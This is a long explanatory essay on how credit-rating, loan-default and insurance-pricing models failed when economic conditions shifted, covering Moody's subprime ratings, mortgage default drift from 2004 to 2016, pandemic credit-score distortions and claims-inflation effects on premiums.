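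A mortgage bond of this kind pays investors out of thousands of home loans, and the seller divides it into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lower tranches first, so if a pool holds $100 million of loans and the top tranche is $80 million, investors in the top tranche lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. Moody's main job was to decide how large this cushion, called credit enhancement, had to be for the top tranche to get the highest grade, Aaa. Sellers wanted a small cushion because they could then sell more of the pool as Aaa.

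For each deal, the seller sent a file describing the loans. An analyst ran it through Moody's model to get an expected loss and a suggested cushion, discussed the deal with the seller and made a recommendation. A committee of analysts and managers then voted on the rating.

The loans in those files changed. According to Omidvar and colleagues, the market for subprime mortgages, which lenders make to people with weak credit records, grew from $70 billion in 1996 to $520 billion in 2004. The share of mortgages with little or no documentation of the borrower's finances rose from under 2% before 2000 to over 27% between 2004 and 2007.

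The 1996 model estimated how likely each loan was to default from features such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, based on loan pools from 1987 to 1992. Analysts used these estimates to calculate a loss for the pool and compared the pool with others they had rated before.

M3, which Moody's launched in 2003, used data on more than 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit. It simulated how each loan would perform in 1,250 possible economies, with different paths for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. The simulation was a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each period's values depend on those of earlier periods plus random shocks. Moody's fed in new economic data every quarter to keep the starting point current, but the equations still described how the economy had moved in the past.

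M3 Subprime followed in 2006, using a ten-year history of about two million subprime loans and the same simulated economies as M3. Reusing those economies made sense, because the unemployment rate in Texas doesn't depend on who takes out a mortgage, but any gap in M3's range of economies carried over to the new model.

In the data, house prices had fallen in individual states but never across the whole country. If ten regions each have a one in ten chance of falling prices in a given year, and they fall independently, all ten will fall together once in ten billion years. A set of 1,250 simulations will practically never include such a year. If something national, such as a withdrawal of cheap credit, can push prices down everywhere at once, joint falls are far more common, but a modeller whose records include no such event cannot estimate how much more common. Moody's built correlations between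 states into M3, but it estimated them from that same history.

The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that house prices rose on average across the economies that Moody's model simulated, and that Moody's did not give more weight to a fall in prices as actual prices reached record levels. National prices then fell by 38%. Jay Siegel, a former manager who helped to develop the model, told the commission that the drop was "more stressful than the statistics call for".

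### The paper's four mechanisms

Omidvar and colleagues attribute the failure to four mechanisms. One, "bounded retheorisation", means making small changes to a model when the world has changed a lot. Moody's added variables and computing power but kept its existing links between state house prices and defaults. Its chief credit officer testified that years of success "may have induced managers to merely fine-tune the existing system". Moody's said in 2007 that it had raised its expected losses and cushions for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, which would turn a 20% cushion into 26%. This is the same sort of repair as multiplying every probability of default.

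The paper also makes the more specific claim that Moody's derived its loss curves for subprime loans from the history of prime loans, but the evidence for this is weak. The interview the paper quotes mentions only an average of past performance, and Moody's description of M3 Subprime refers to subprime data. The broader point is easier to support. M3 used data on good-credit loans to rate riskier Alt-A loans, and the FCIC reports that Moody's rated subprime deals with the 1996 model until late 2006, after the housing market had peaked.

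"Sedimentation of assumptions" concerns the data fed into models. Moody's continued to believe that better technology had made lenders' information more accurate, even as lenders asked borrowers for less and less proof of income. It also kept treating credit scores as the main predictor of default, although people had learned how to raise their scores artificially. Jerome Fons, a former managing director, said that a senior committee he sat on never discussed the decline in lending standards, though he thought it should have.

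Under "simulation of the unknown future", analysts use the 1,250 economies in place of their own thinking about what might happen. Siegel said that a historical relationship in the data, if it seemed robust enough, was "almost like a legal precedent" for projections. This is similar to the default rule above, in which past patterns are assumed to hold until somebody proves otherwise.

"Specialised compartmentalisation" is the split between a model's builders and its users. Mathematicians built the simulation, mortgage analysts set many of the parameters, and committees decided how far to rely on the result. Nobody was responsible for the whole model, and Siegel said few people understood it. Committees also applied different rules of thumb. According to a complaint in a 2007 email, the extra cushion required to move a bond up to Aaa ranged from 10% to a third of the bond's size, depending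 on who chaired the meeting.

In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued the year before. In October it downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion. National Mortgage News reported that these made up 7.8%, by original value, of the 2006 subprime securities of their type that Moody's had rated, and that the agency affirmed its Aaa ratings on another $258.6 billion. By mid-2008 Moody's had downgraded 83% of Aaa mortgage tranches, according to Omidvar and colleagues. In 2017 it agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle claims by the US government, 21 states and the District of Columbia, as Warwick Business School's *Moody blues* recounts.

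### Inertia or incentive

Moody's staff knew the data were too optimistic, so an account in which the firm trusted an old model for too long is incomplete. Roger Stein, who led the group that built M3 Subprime, told the FCIC in 2010 that a model could do without adjustment only if the data were plentiful and covered several economic cycles, the model was complete, and the world stayed much the same. He did not think Moody's had believed that any of these conditions held.

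Stein's group therefore raised the predicted losses until they matched what the mortgage analysts expected. The group assumed, for example, that fewer borrowers would pay off their loans early, which left more loans in the pool to default, and treated loans with little documentation as riskier than the records implied. To set the Aaa cushion, it took each pool's loss in the worst of the 1,250 economies and more than doubled it. According to Stein, the historical data alone would have produced much smaller cushions.

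So the staff expected the future to be worse than the training window, but they had only their own judgement to tell them how much worse. The adjustment also created a loop, because analysts' expectations set the level of the model's losses, which then went to committees of analysts as a reason for a rating. If the model and the analysts agreed, that was partly because Stein's group had made them agree. Stein had already worried about this in 2007, when he wrote in an email that ad hoc rules were bringing the firm closer to "building models that ape analysts' expectations".

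He argued in defence that the model still ranked pools consistently and let investors see what drove a rating, while the analysts supplied the overall level of losses. This would work if a crash increased every pool's losses by the same proportion. Suppose two pools lose 5% and 6% in the worst simulated economy, where house prices are flat. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 12.5% and 15%. In a real crash, the pool whose borrowers had made small deposits might lose 35% and the other 12%. No single multiplier gets both right, because the mild simulation contains hardly any information about how loans with small deposits would perform in a crash.

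Committees also departed from the model in the sellers' favour. In 2007 Moody's told Citigroup by email that its M3 Subprime model had projected higher losses for a deal than the committee settled on. Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches within a year. Siegel described committees that departed in the other direction, adding to the model's cushion for lenders they distrusted. But inertia cannot explain why a committee would set aside a stricter figure from its own model.

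Money is the obvious alternative explanation, since sellers paid for the ratings and could take their business to a rival agency. The FCIC found that Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products grew more than fourfold, reaching close to half of its rating revenue in the peak years. Froeba (2010), a former employee, testified that Moody's never explicitly ordered staff to put market share ahead of quality, but that support inside the firm eroded for any analysis that threatened market share. *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*, a news report on a Senate hearing, describes testimony from former staff of Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's that managers ignored warnings about outdated models and, for fear of losing business, refused to reassess existing deals.

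*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reached a similar view. It found that analysts at both agencies knew about lax lending, rising fraud and unsustainable house prices, and that the agencies had published warnings as early as 2003 while they continued to issue inflated ratings.

But an agency with no conflict of interest might have made much the same mistake about house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that borrowers and investors made reasonable choices given their beliefs about house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. They reject the view that insiders caused the crisis by deceiving everyone else. Analysts at the time generally understood that a large fall in prices would be disastrous, but thought it unlikely. Investors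 who bought the bonds with their own money had a strong financial incentive to judge that risk correctly.

The two explanations probably account for different parts of the failure. The belief that national house prices would not fall far came from the historical record, and people with no stake in Moody's fees shared it. Fees better explain why Moody's took until late 2006 to build a subprime model and why warnings from its own staff had so little effect. A model that required larger cushions would have driven sellers to a competitor, so any manager who preferred to fine-tune the old one was also protecting the firm's revenue. The October 2007 affirmations fit honest misjudgement better than profit-seeking because the market for new subprime deals had already collapsed, though Moody's would also have been embarrassed to admit a larger error.

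A study of one firm cannot show how much models and human inertia each contributed. Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme case, and their main evidence is what employees said after the crisis, when blaming failed assumptions was safer than admitting they had wanted the fees. Much of that testimony was under oath, which makes it more credible. The FCIC faulted financial firms and rating agencies for too often letting models replace judgement, but it attributed the crisis to human action and inaction, not to "computer models gone haywire". At Moody's, human and model failures are hard to separate because the staff had built their judgement into the model.

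### Language models as advisers

Language models could add to human inertia if they also tend to favour the existing course. The clearest evidence comes from outside finance. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several leading models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. Some dilemmas were about whether to break a moral rule to bring about a better result. The models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people.

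A second experiment, with 474 people, varied the wording. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question was about acting or holding back. The pattern appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

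These results apply only loosely to financial advice. Refusing to break a promise or harm someone may reflect a moral rule, and no such rule forbids selling a bond. A lean towards "no" also differs from status quo bias. A model with that lean might answer "no" to both "Should I sell my bonds?" and "Should I keep my bonds?", and only the first answer favours the existing holding. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

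Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question would be a more direct test. A tester could describe the same client and four investments many times, changing only which one the client already holds, and state that switching costs nothing. If a model recommended municipal bonds in 30% of neutral cases and 50% of cases where the client already held them, the 20-point gap would measure its status quo bias. The tester would also need cases where the client should switch, such as when a client about to retire has everything in one company's shares, to find out whether the bias is strong enough to override a good reason.

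In lending, such a bias would most likely enter through paperwork, since the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops did not use generative AI to score borrowers. A credit officer might give an AI assistant last year's review of a company and ask for an update. The draft would start from last year's conclusion, and the officer, with forty more reviews to finish, would need a reason to change it.

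## Credit models when the economy changes

A lender eventually learns from its loans whether a model's status quo assumption held. American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 offer an unusually good test because those years include a boom, a crash and a recovery. Kiefer and Mayock used them to measure how wrong a lender would be if it fitted a model to one year's loans and applied it to another's.

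### Mortgages from 2004 to 2016

Kiefer and Mayock used a commercial database of monthly records kept by the companies that collect mortgage payments. The database has covered between 37% and 70% of the US market since 2004. They counted a loan as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, went bankrupt or entered foreclosure. For each year, they fitted one logistic model to home-purchase loans and another to refinancings. The features were facts a lender knows on the day it lends, such as the loan-to-value ratio, the credit score, the ratio of debt payments to income, and whether the interest rate is fixed.

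They then applied each year's model to every year's loans. Thirteen years of models and thirteen years of loans make 169 pairs for each type of loan. In 13 of those pairs the model meets the loans it was fitted to, and a logistic model's total is always exactly right there, so 156 pairs are real tests. The measure of error was

error = 100 × (expected defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

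where expected defaults are the sum of the PDs that the model gives to all the loans. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 2% each, it expects 20 defaults. If 80 of them default, the error is −75%.

The model fitted to 2015 purchase loans underestimated defaults among purchase loans made in 2007 by more than 84%. It predicted at most 17,000 defaults, but about 107,000 of the 906,000 loans defaulted. The 2007 model, applied to 2015 loans, predicted about 44,500 defaults when there were 9,619, which is the 363% overestimate mentioned earlier. The first error is larger as a ratio, since the 2015 model's prediction was too low by a factor of more than six and the 2007 model's was too high by a factor of 4.6. The second error has the larger percentage only because an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, while an overestimate has no upper limit.

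These figures also allow a rough split between population drift and concept drift. The 2007 model gave an average PD of 11.8% for the 2007 borrowers and about 6.6% for the 2015 borrowers, partly because the average credit score was 737 in 2015, up from 705. But only 1.4% of the 2015 borrowers defaulted. On this reckoning, better borrowers account for the fall from 11.8% to 6.6%, and a change in the relation between features and default accounts for the further fall to 1.4%. Under the 2015 model, the change in borrowers accounts for even less, since that model gave the 2007 borrowers an average PD below 2%.

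A one-year gap between the training loans and the new loans could be enough to cause large errors. The model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults by 37% among 2007 purchase loans and by more than 52% among 2007 refinancings. Its average predicted probability of default for the 2007 purchase borrowers was about 7.4%, lower than the 8.6% default rate in its training year, so by 2006 standards the new borrowers looked slightly safer. But the economy got worse after they borrowed. In the two years after the 2006 group took out their loans, local house prices fell by about 5% on average and local unemployment rates rose by about a quarter. For the 2007 group, prices fell by 12% and unemployment rates more than doubled.

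A lender in 2007 could not have done even that well, because it would not have known the two-year outcomes of its 2006 loans until the end of 2008. The newest full year of loans with complete outcomes was 2004, and 3.5% of that year's purchase loans defaulted.

The same method produced small errors when conditions were steady. Predictions from the model fitted to 2012 purchase loans were 5% too high for 2013 and 20% too low for 2016, and the errors for 2014 and 2015 fell between those two. A lender that began checking its models in 2012 would have seen four years of fairly reassuring results.

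### Models that know how the economy turned out

Lenders often add forecasts of house prices and unemployment to their models. Kiefer and Mayock tested how much perfect forecasts would help by giving the logistic models the actual change in local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the 24 months after each loan. They called these "perfect foresight" models.

Perfect foresight about the economy reduced the errors a lot in some cases. With it, the model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 purchase loans by 12% instead of 37%, and on refinancings by 32% instead of more than 52%. But over longer gaps the errors stayed large. Even with perfect foresight, the model fitted to 2005 loans predicted 109% too many purchase defaults for 2015, and the model fitted to 2015 loans predicted 74% too few for 2005. The problem wasn't confined to the crash, since the model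 fitted to 2009 loans was 42% too high for 2015. The models would do worse with real economic forecasts, which are sometimes wrong.

One reason is that the weights in these models depend on the period. Default usually follows some trigger, such as owing more than the house is worth, often combined with a loss of income. Kiefer and Mayock set this out as a pair of equations, which in simplified form are

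chance of default = a + b × chance of a trigger

chance of a trigger = c + d × loan-to-value ratio

A lender can't observe the trigger in advance, so it fits default directly to the loan-to-value ratio. The ratio's weight is b × d, where b is the trigger's effect on default and d is the ratio's effect on the trigger. Suppose that owing more than the house is worth always raises the chance of default by 30 percentage points, so b stays at 0.3. In the household survey described earlier, a loan-to-value ratio ten points higher raised the chance of that trigger by about one percentage point around 2000 and by more than five in 2009. The same ten points would therefore raise the chance of default by 0.3 points in the first period and 1.6 in the second. The weight grows about fivefold even though borrowers respond to the trigger in the same way.

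The link between credit scores and default is similarly unstable. In the model for 2007 purchase loans, a borrower with a score above 800 was 36 percentage points less likely to default than one with a score of 550 or less. In the model for 2016 loans, the difference was 4.8 points. The gap is smaller partly because a 36-point difference is impossible when hardly anyone defaults.

Kiefer and Mayock also used the share of income that a household spent on its mortgage to predict the same share two years later, and this relation barely changed. For an average household, the prediction stayed between 15.2% and 16.4% in every survey from 1999 to 2015. The payment share is therefore a more dependable guide to a borrower's later finances than the size of the deposit, though the survey analysis did not test how well the payment share predicts default.

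### Training on a mixture of years

If each year's weights reflect that year's economy, a model fitted to good and bad years together should avoid the worst errors. This is why Kiefer and Mayock built the mixed-year models mentioned earlier, fitting each one to every year except the one they wanted to predict. The table gives results for purchase loans in five of the thirteen years. A minus sign means the model predicted too few defaults.

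| Loans made in | Actual default rate | Range of errors, single-year models | Error, mixed-year model | Error, mixed-year model with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.1% | −76% to +168% | +47% | −7% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −85% to 0% | −55% | −4% |
| 2010 | 3.3% | −40% to +148% | +30% | +18% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | −40% to +225% | +68% | −1% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | 0% to +363% | +111% | +32% |

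The mixed-year logistic model avoided the extremes in every year, but it was still badly wrong about 2007 and 2015 because an average over the cycle is too low for a crash and too high for a boom. Adding perfect foresight reduced the errors for purchase loans to between −16% and +32% in all thirteen years. Neither mixed-year training nor foresight did this alone, because the model needed the mixture of years to estimate how much falling prices matter and the foresight to supply the actual fall.

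A lender can keep old crisis data. It can't have perfect foresight, but it can use the model to estimate what would happen if prices fell by 12%. A lender in 2007 would have struggled to do even that, because nearly all the loans in this data that had been through falling prices came from 2006 and later. The result is also weaker than the purchase figures suggest. For refinancings in 2014 and 2015, the mixed-year model with perfect foresight overpredicted defaults by 303% and 563%, which was worse than any single-year model with perfect foresight.

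The random forest gained much less from mixed data. When fitted to the other twelve years, it overpredicted 2007 purchase defaults by 216%, while the predictions of forests fitted to a single year ranged from 96% too low to 55% too high. Mixing years did prevent the forest's worst underestimates, some of which were close to 100% too low.

This result is not enough to conclude that machine learning copes badly with a changing economy. Kiefer and Mayock added up the logistic model's probabilities, but for the forest they counted defaults by the 70% voting rule described earlier, set using 2004 loans. They also grew each tree on equal numbers of defaults and repayments. Such a count may be far from the true total even when the forest ranks borrowers well. They point out that forests do best with many features, some of them irrelevant, while they had only a few features, whose effects mostly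 run in one direction. They did not test gradient boosting, which is now the more common choice for credit.

### When lenders change their behaviour

In the mortgage results, the economy changed after the loans were made, but a model can also fail because lenders start choosing borrowers differently. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were increasingly selling their loans to investors through mortgage bonds, a practice called securitisation.

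Suppose a group of loan applicants all have the same credit score and deposit. Half have secure jobs and would default 4% of the time, and the other half have shaky jobs and would default 12% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to phone each employer, and it lends only to the first half, so its default rate is 4%. If the lender then starts selling its loans, the buyer pays according to the score and deposit, since those are what the lender reports. The lender stops phoning employers and lends to everyone, and the default rate rises to 8%. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 4%, and nothing in the new applications would reveal the change.

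The phone call is an example of soft information, which a lender can gather but does not report. Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as securitisation grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the reported facts, and a loan's rate became a worse predictor of whether it would default. A model fitted in the years of low securitisation then predicted too few defaults in the later years. The shortfall was concentrated among borrowers for whom soft information matters most, whom Rajan and colleagues identified in an earlier draft as those with low credit scores and little documentation.

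Kiefer and Mayock think securitisation is not a sufficient explanation. Investors bought almost no new mortgage bonds of this kind after 2008, yet models fitted to one post-crisis year still did badly on others. They are right, but falling house prices can't be the full explanation either. According to their summary of the earlier study, the model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults for loans from 2001 onwards, and American house prices were rising for the first few of those years. The recession of 2001 may account for some of that shortfall. The two explanations are compatible, since careless lending does the most damage when house prices fall.

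A lender can run a scenario to prepare for a fall in house prices, but not for a change in its own standards that nobody recorded. The lender's staff know whether they have stopped phoning employers, but the buyer of the loans, who relies most heavily on the model, does not. Moody's was in the same position as the buyer, because its committees worked from the sellers' files.

### Whether machine learning degrades faster

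When economic conditions change, machine-learning models might lose more accuracy than scorecards because they fit their training data more closely, or less because they capture real patterns that scorecards miss. Researchers have reported both results.

*How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a 2019 paper by Federal Reserve Bank of Boston economists Wang and Perkins, compared logistic regression with random forests and gradient boosting on loans from LendingClub, then the largest American online lender of unsecured personal loans. Wang and Perkins fitted a separate set of models to each month's three-year loans from November 2008 to September 2015. To separate drift from chance, they tested each model on held-back loans from the same month, when conditions had not changed, and on loans from later months.

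Wang and Perkins found that machine-learning methods predicted default more accurately than logistic regression, with a larger advantage over the near horizon than beyond a year. They also found some evidence that the advantage shrank on loans from outside the training month. Adding loans to the training data increased the advantage only up to a certain quantity, which they attribute to drift. A lender has to wait three years to learn how three-year loans turned out, so it would mostly be using its models at the longer horizon, where the advantage was smaller.

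They also give an example of how a tree's failure to extrapolate can matter in an improving economy. Unemployment fell steadily after the 2009 recession, so a tree fitted to loans from late 2009 may keep predicting the defaults of a weak labour market for years. They warn that in the next downturn the same weakness could lead a tree to predict too few defaults and cause severe losses.

Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, concluded nearly the opposite, that logistic regression and neural networks degrade more than ensembles of trees. They fitted the models once and measured their AUC over twelve later periods. They used LendingClub loans from 2015 to 2018, loans recorded by the US Small Business Administration, and loans for two-wheeled vehicles in India. The changes below are each model's last AUC minus its first.

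| Loans | Time covered | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 12 months | −0.030 | −0.044 | −0.018 | 0.000 |
| US small businesses | 12 quarters | −0.061 | −0.052 | −0.049 | −0.080 |
| Indian vehicles | 12 months | −0.094 | −0.058 | −0.059 | −0.064 |

Gradient boosting lost less performance than logistic regression on all three sets of loans, but the rest of the claim is less secure. On the LendingClub loans, the random forest lost the most and the neural network lost nothing, although the network started from a lower score. The small-business results also call for some caution. Gradient boosting began with an AUC of 0.94 on those loans, which is unusually high for predicting default from an application, so one of the features may have contained information about how the loan turned out.

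A third result suggests that the choice of method makes little difference. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.882 for logistic regression on loans from after the training period, about 0.885 for XGBoost (a popular form of gradient boosting), and about 0.890 for a new method that tracks each borrower's credit behaviour over time. All three did slightly worse on these later loans than on loans from the training period, and they ranked in the same order on both.

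Differences in the data explain some of this disagreement. The 2025 study had 150 features for each LendingClub loan, which gives tree models many combinations to find, while the mortgage records had only a handful of features with simple effects. Neither American dataset in the 2025 study has a recession in its test period. The LendingClub loans had all reached their outcomes by the end of 2019, and the small-business tests began in 2002, just after a recession. Wang and Perkins likewise describe their data as covering mostly the expansion phase of a single cycle. These comparisons therefore measure how models age in fairly good times. Only the mortgage study covers a crash, and it did not test boosting.

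The choice of metric matters as much, because AUC measures only ranking and can stay high while PDs are far too low. Kiefer and Mayock measured totals instead because they wanted to know whether models predict the level of defaults. A bank comparing models can get opposite answers from the two measures even when no time has passed. In the benchmark described earlier, Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3, which ranked borrowers best, systematically predicted too low an average PD.

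Wang and Perkins found that machine learning's lead over logistic regression narrowed, which doesn't mean that logistic regression overtook it. In the 2025 study, gradient boosting had a higher AUC than logistic regression in the last period on all three sets of loans. For a lender choosing between them, the final AUC matters more than how much it fell, provided that the lender also checks the predicted probabilities of default (PDs).

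Retraining can reverse the comparison. Amed and colleagues also refitted each model as new outcomes arrived, leaving a gap before each test to allow for label delay. On the small-business loans, a random forest refitted to a moving window ended with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.826 for one they did not refit. Logistic regression improved only from 0.715 to 0.744. A forest can adapt much more freely, so it gained more from new data. On the LendingClub loans, logistic regression gained 0.036 and boosting gained 0.023. Boosting still came out ahead on both, and on the Indian loans refitting raised boosting's AUC from 0.574 to 0.628 but barely changed logistic regression's.

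Machine learning is likely to hold up well when the economy changes if a lender refits its model every month, but it may not if the lender refits every three years. The banks in the European Central Bank's workshops kept their models fixed between deliberate updates, so they are closer to the second case.

The usual way of choosing a model, by comparing results on the data used to fit it, doesn't settle which model will do better on later loans either. *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Brazil's central bank, used about 200,000 small-business loans a month from 425 lenders between 2014 and 2017. It compared models fitted to one bank's loans with models fitted to the loans of the whole financial system. All of them used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops features that add little. The single-bank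 models did better on the data used to fit them, but the model that did better on that data also did better on later loans in only 26 of 48 comparisons, or 54%. Choosing at random would do at least that well about a third of the time.

The best alternative was a simulation that averaged the two models' predictions, generated artificial defaults from the averages, and chose the model whose predictions matched those defaults more closely. It picked the better model in 34 of 48 comparisons. The 48 comparisons come from only six banks and eight months, so they are not independent, and the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. The measure was the correlation between predictions and defaults, which, like AUC, is a poor guide to whether the predicted default probabilities are too high or too low overall.

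*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression, boosting and random forests to diagnose which type of shift has occurred, rather than to find the best method. The diagnosis is probably more useful to a lender with a failing model. If the mix of borrowers has changed, a more flexible method may help. If a recession or a drop in lending standards has changed how the features relate to default, every method fitted to the old loans will be wrong by roughly the same amount.

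### Credit scores in the pandemic

The downturn that Wang and Perkins had warned about came within months of their paper, and it did not resemble any in the training data. American unemployment rose above 14% in April 2020. In the earlier example of a scorecard with a weight of 0.3 for unemployment, that rate would have raised the woman's PD from 2% to about 23%. But Americans missed fewer payments than before. Congress sent most adults three rounds of relief payments and raised unemployment benefits, and lenders let borrowers postpone what they owed. A model trained on the link between unemployment and default in 2008 now predicted far too many defaults, which is one reason banks adjusted their loss provisions by hand.

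Pandemic relief also changed the features that go into credit models. A law passed in March 2020 required lenders to keep reporting accounts as current if borrowers were up to date when they agreed to a pause in payments. The government also paused payments on federal student loans, which appeared on credit records as current. Average credit scores rose, even though millions of people had lost their jobs.

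Suppose the woman in the invented scorecard example had missed her payment in 2020 under an agreed pause, so that it doesn't appear on her record. Her log-odds of default would fall by 0.8, and her PD would drop from 2% to 0.9%. If she had also used relief money to cut her card balances from 60% of her limits to 30%, her log-odds would fall by another 0.3, and her PD would be about 0.7%.

Only part of that improvement is real. Owing less on her cards does make her safer, at least until the balances climb again, and would give her a PD of about 1.5% if the missed payment still counted. The rest of the improvement comes from the missed payment being absent from her record, so the bank charges her £40 for expected losses when it should charge about £90. The effect matters more near the cut-off. The same two changes would take an applicant with a PD of 8%, whom the bank means to refuse, down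 to 2.8%, well inside the limit.

This is the concept drift described earlier. "No missed payments" used to mean that a borrower had kept up, but for a while it also appeared on the records of people who had not. Neither the model nor a loan officer could distinguish the two groups from those records.

Lenders then relied on these scores while they competed for customers in 2021 and 2022. Many of the loans went badly once the relief ended, particularly car loans to people with low scores, who fell behind more often than similar borrowers had before the pandemic. The scores may not be the only cause, because the same borrowers faced other financial pressures. Car prices had jumped, so they had borrowed more against vehicles that later lost value. Food and rent rose faster than many people's wages, and interest rates went up. A fair test would compare borrowers who paused a payment in 2020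 with borrowers who did not, matching people who had equal scores and took out similar loans in the same month. The first group should have defaulted more often if the scores were at fault, and about as often as the second if the cause was the cost of living.

Loans made in 2019 and 2020 have unusually few defaults because pandemic relief payments arrived during their outcome period. A model trained on them will learn that job losses hardly affect defaults. A lender that leaves them out has to rely on older loans or wait for newer ones, whose features the paused reporting distorted.

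Student loans distorted credit records the longest. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year the government kept missed payments off credit records. These began to reappear in early 2025, and borrowers who had fallen behind saw their scores drop sharply within a few weeks. Some of them had been struggling for a long time, but lenders could not see this in their records.

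## Insurance prices built on past losses

A lender that finds its scorecard out of date can charge the next applicant more. An insurer whose prices are out of date often needs a regulator's permission to change them, and it has to honour every policy it has already sold at the old price. It also relies on more estimates than a lender does, because it has to estimate the final cost of past claims as well as future ones.

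### From past claims to a premium

Actuaries start from the principle that premiums have to cover claims, expenses and profit, which *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, calls the fundamental insurance equation. The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums. An insurer that spends 30% of its premiums on running costs and wants to keep 5% as profit can pay out 65% in claims, so its target loss ratio is 65%.

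Suppose this insurer is setting its 2026 car insurance prices in 2025. In 2024 it covered 100,000 cars and received 8,000 claims, which have cost £20 million so far.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2024 claims so far | | £20 million |
| Allow for claims that are still open | × 1.2 | £24 million |
| Cost per car | ÷ 100,000 | £240 |
| Allow for claims inflation | × 1.04^2.5 | £265 |
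| Premium at the target loss ratio | ÷ 0.65 | £407 |

The insurer multiplies by 1.2 because, in earlier years, total claims ended up 20% higher than the amount known at the same stage. Without this step, recent results can look far too good. In a worked example from *Mechanics of Pricing & How To Speak Like An Actuary*, by the actuary Parnell, known claims are 72% of premiums for 2021, 49% for 2023 and only 33% for 2024, largely because the 2024 claims have had less time to grow.

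The £240 comes from multiplying a frequency of 0.08 claims per car by a severity, or average cost per claim, of £3,000. Actuaries attach a date to severity for the same reason that they allow for open claims. In Werner and Modlin's example, 7,500 claims have reported losses of $18.75 million after 18 months, so the severity is $2,500 as of 18 months.

The trend factor then adjusts the cost for inflation. The 2024 claims happened, on average, in the middle of that year. The insurer will sell one-year policies throughout 2026, so their claims will happen around the start of 2027 on average. The factor therefore covers two and a half years of inflation, which the insurer assumes will continue at 4% a year.

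Pricing from past losses makes two status quo assumptions: that reported claims will grow at the same pace as before, and that costs will keep rising at the same rate. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) warns against confusing a premium's precision with its accuracy. An insurer can quote £407.27, but the 27 pence means very little if the assumed 4% rise in costs is wrong.

### When claims inflation jumps

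Suppose claims costs rise at 12% a year for eighteen of those thirty months, and at 4% for the rest. The loss ratio becomes

65% × (1.12 / 1.04)^1.5 = 72.6%

The insurer pays out £296 per car instead of £265. With expenses at 30% of premiums, its combined ratio (claims and expenses as a share of premiums) is almost 103%. It loses about £11 a car instead of making the planned £20 profit. To return to a 65% loss ratio, it would have to raise the premium by about 12%, to £455.

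An insurer can easily be exposed to eighteen months of unexpected inflation. If inflation jumps on 1 January, the actuaries may need six months of claims to be convinced, and the regulator may take another six months to approve a higher price. The insurer then sells its last policy at the old price on 31 December, and the claims on that policy arrive, on average, six months later.

| Source of delay | Unexpected inflation so far | Loss ratio |
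|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 6 months | 67.5% |
| Getting approval | 12 months | 70.0% |
| Running off the old policy | 18 months | 72.6% |

A better pricing model could shorten only the time it takes to notice. An insurer free to change its prices would avoid the wait for approval but still face the other two delays. Competition can add another, because an insurer that raises its prices before its rivals loses customers to them. Each extra quarter at the old price adds more than a percentage point to the loss ratio.

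Actuaries who notice the jump may still underestimate it. They commonly estimate the trend by fitting an exponential curve to several years of quarterly claims costs. If costs rose at 4% a year for the first eight quarters and 12% for the last four, the curve fitted to all twelve rises by about 6.5% a year. A shorter window would respond faster, but random variation in claims would affect the estimate more.

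### Where machine learning enters

Insurers use machine learning mostly for risk segmentation, which means dividing the total cost among customers. Suppose that half of the 100,000 cars cost £150 each in 2024 and the other half £330, but the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone £407. A rival fits a gradient-boosted model that can distinguish the two groups and offers the cheaper one £255. If that whole group switches, the first insurer keeps only customers who cost £364 each after inflation at 4% a year, and its loss ratio rises to 89%.

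This is a strong reason to use machine learning, but it has little to do with the trend factor. If claims inflation then jumps for everyone, the rival's loss ratio rises to about 73% in both of its groups, but its model still ranks drivers correctly, as the credit model did in the earlier four-band example.

Modelling each type of claim separately helps when costs rise unevenly. If used car prices jump, the insurer pays more to replace written-off cars but no more for whiplash. Separate estimates let the insurer raise the right prices, provided somebody gives each type of claim its own cost trend.

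Machine learning can also estimate severity, either for future claims or for a particular open one. Trees fitted to past repair bills cannot extrapolate, so they would underestimate bills as prices rise. The usual remedy is to restate the old bills in current prices before fitting, which requires someone to choose a trend factor. Models that estimate the final cost of open claims can also be too low. If a parts shortage slows repairs, claims will look smaller than usual at twelve months, and a model trained on normal years will underestimate the final bill.

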